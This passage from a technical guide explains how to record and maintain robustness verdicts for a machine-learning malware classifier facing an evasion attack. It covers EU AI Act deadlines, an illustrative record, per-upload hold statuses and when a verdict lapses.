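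The Act also defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment of the system, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and assessed in advance is therefore not a substantial modification. The record should state whether the provider's plan covered the retraining, much as a medical manufacturer would check a change against its FDA plan.

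#### The dates as amended in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties, in part because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The logging and robustness requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

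The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents have applied since that day to high-risk AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I. On that reading, the delay to logging did not postpone monitoring for providers of these systems.

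### A complete record for the running example

The table shows a full record for the production model in the running example, here called version 7. The test results and costs match the earlier calculations, and the remaining details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7, blocking threshold 0.6, with hashes of the weights, preprocessing code and software libraries |
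| Attack identifier | A-17, discovered on 2 March |
| Variants covered | Malicious files padded with harmless text, as in the ten captured templates |
| Variants not covered | Padded files that the attacker has also packed |
| Acceptance bar | Set on 3 March, before testing: 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of files, with up to 1,000 queries per file |
| Replay test | 12 wrong labels on 300 uploads (4%); only ten templates, so no reliable bound |
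| Variant test | Not run |
| Re-optimised attack on the model | 144 wrong labels on 300 unrelated files (48%, 95% interval 42% to 54%) |
| Re-optimised attack on the model and detector together | Not run |
| Robustness verdict | Does not withstand A-17 |
| Decision | Limit uploads per account at once, then retrain |
| Reason | Cutting the success rate from 48% to 4% would save about $21,800 a day, for a one-off cost of $20,000 |
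| Assumptions | 100 attack uploads a day; attackers adapt; the detector prevents no damage |
| Person responsible | Head of malware detection, 5 March |
| Events that void the verdict | A new model version, a new variant, a change to preprocessing or the threshold, or an error in the test |

The two "not run" entries are there because a reader could mistake a blank for a pass. The assumptions let a later reader redo the calculation if, for example, the detector turns out to stop most of the re-optimised files.

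The retrained model, version 8, needs its own record. Suppose the team re-optimises the attack against it, using 1,500 unrelated malicious files, and 60 get through. That is 4%, with a 95% upper bound of 4.9%, so version 8 passes. The record for version 7 stays as it is, because it explains why the team retrained.

### A separate status for each upload

Neither record decides what happens to the uploads that the detector flagged. Each of these gets an entry of its own.

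| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Upload | File hash, account and time |
| Flag | Detector version and score |
| Model output | "Harmless", from version 7 |
| Suspected attack | A-17 |
| Input status | **Hold** |
| Evidence for a change of status | None |
| Changed by | Nobody |

The status starts as "hold", and any software that finds the field missing or empty should also treat the upload as held, because a file service has to do something with every upload. VEX implies no status where the author has given none, which is sensible for a catalogue of products.

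Only a reviewer or an approved rule can change an upload's input status, and only by adding evidence about that upload. The software that stores robustness verdicts should not have permission to edit this field. A reviewer may cite version 8's test when considering a file of the tested variant, but must judge each file individually and sign the judgement.

#### How one field can release malware

Suppose the operator instead keeps a single field called "status", and an engineer sets it to "robust" to record that version 8 meets the acceptance bar for attack A-17. Later, a colleague who wants to clear the backlog writes a script that releases every held upload labelled "harmless" if the status is "robust".

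The held labels came from version 7. If attackers had already adapted to that version, one day's queue would contain about 1,032 uploads labelled "harmless", of which 43 would be malicious. The script would release all 43 even though version 8's test result was correct. At $500 per successful attack, the mistake would cost about $21,600.

Running the queue through version 8 first would help, but it wouldn't make the script safe. At a 4% success rate, version 8 would still label three or four of that day's 90 flagged attack uploads "harmless", and the script would release them. With a separate input status, the script would have read "hold" on every upload and released nothing.

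### When a verdict lapses

Deployment software can check automatically whether a verdict still applies. Each time the classifier starts, the software compares the hashes and threshold in the record with those of the live system. If any differ, it changes the verdict to "under investigation", the VEX status for an unresolved question. Containment measures should stay in place until the team has tested the new version.

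A change to preprocessing counts as a change to the classifier even if the weights stay the same, so a verdict reached before Cylance fixed its parser would not have applied to the repaired product.

A hash check can't reveal a new variant of an attack, so when analysts confirm one, they have to add it to the attack's entry and mark the verdict as under investigation. The old counts remain valid for the old variants, but they no longer support the claim that the model withstands the attack. The same applies if attackers gain more access than the test assumed, for example by stealing a copy of a model that the team had tested only with a limited number of queries.

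A change such as a library update alters a hash but may leave every score the same. If the updated system gives identical scores on a large set of saved clean and attack inputs, an engineer can reasonably renew the verdict, as long as they record the renewal and the reason for it.

### What a fuller record costs

Most entries in the full record already exist by the time the tests finish. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs three hours to assemble them, the record adds $300 to a $20,000 retraining. Writing a record by hand for each of the 1,089 uploads flagged daily would take 36 hours at two minutes each, so software should create those records and people should write entries only when they change a status.

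Storing captured files also has a drawback, because they may contain personal data. An operator that must delete a file can usually keep the test result, but nobody can then repeat the replay test on that file.

A shorter record is enough if errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when a photo app puts a picture in the wrong album. It is also enough if a known attack returns unchanged and the same model version is still in service, because the team can refer to the earlier record and add the date. Even a short record should give the model version, the attack, the test counts, the verdict and the name of the person responsible. If the system holds inputs, the record still needs a separate field for their status.

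Publishing the full record could help attackers, since it lists the variants and defences that the team has not tested. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) says that whether and when to issue a statement is a business decision for most suppliers. An operator could keep the full record internal and publish a short statement with the product versions, the attack, the verdict and the test counts.
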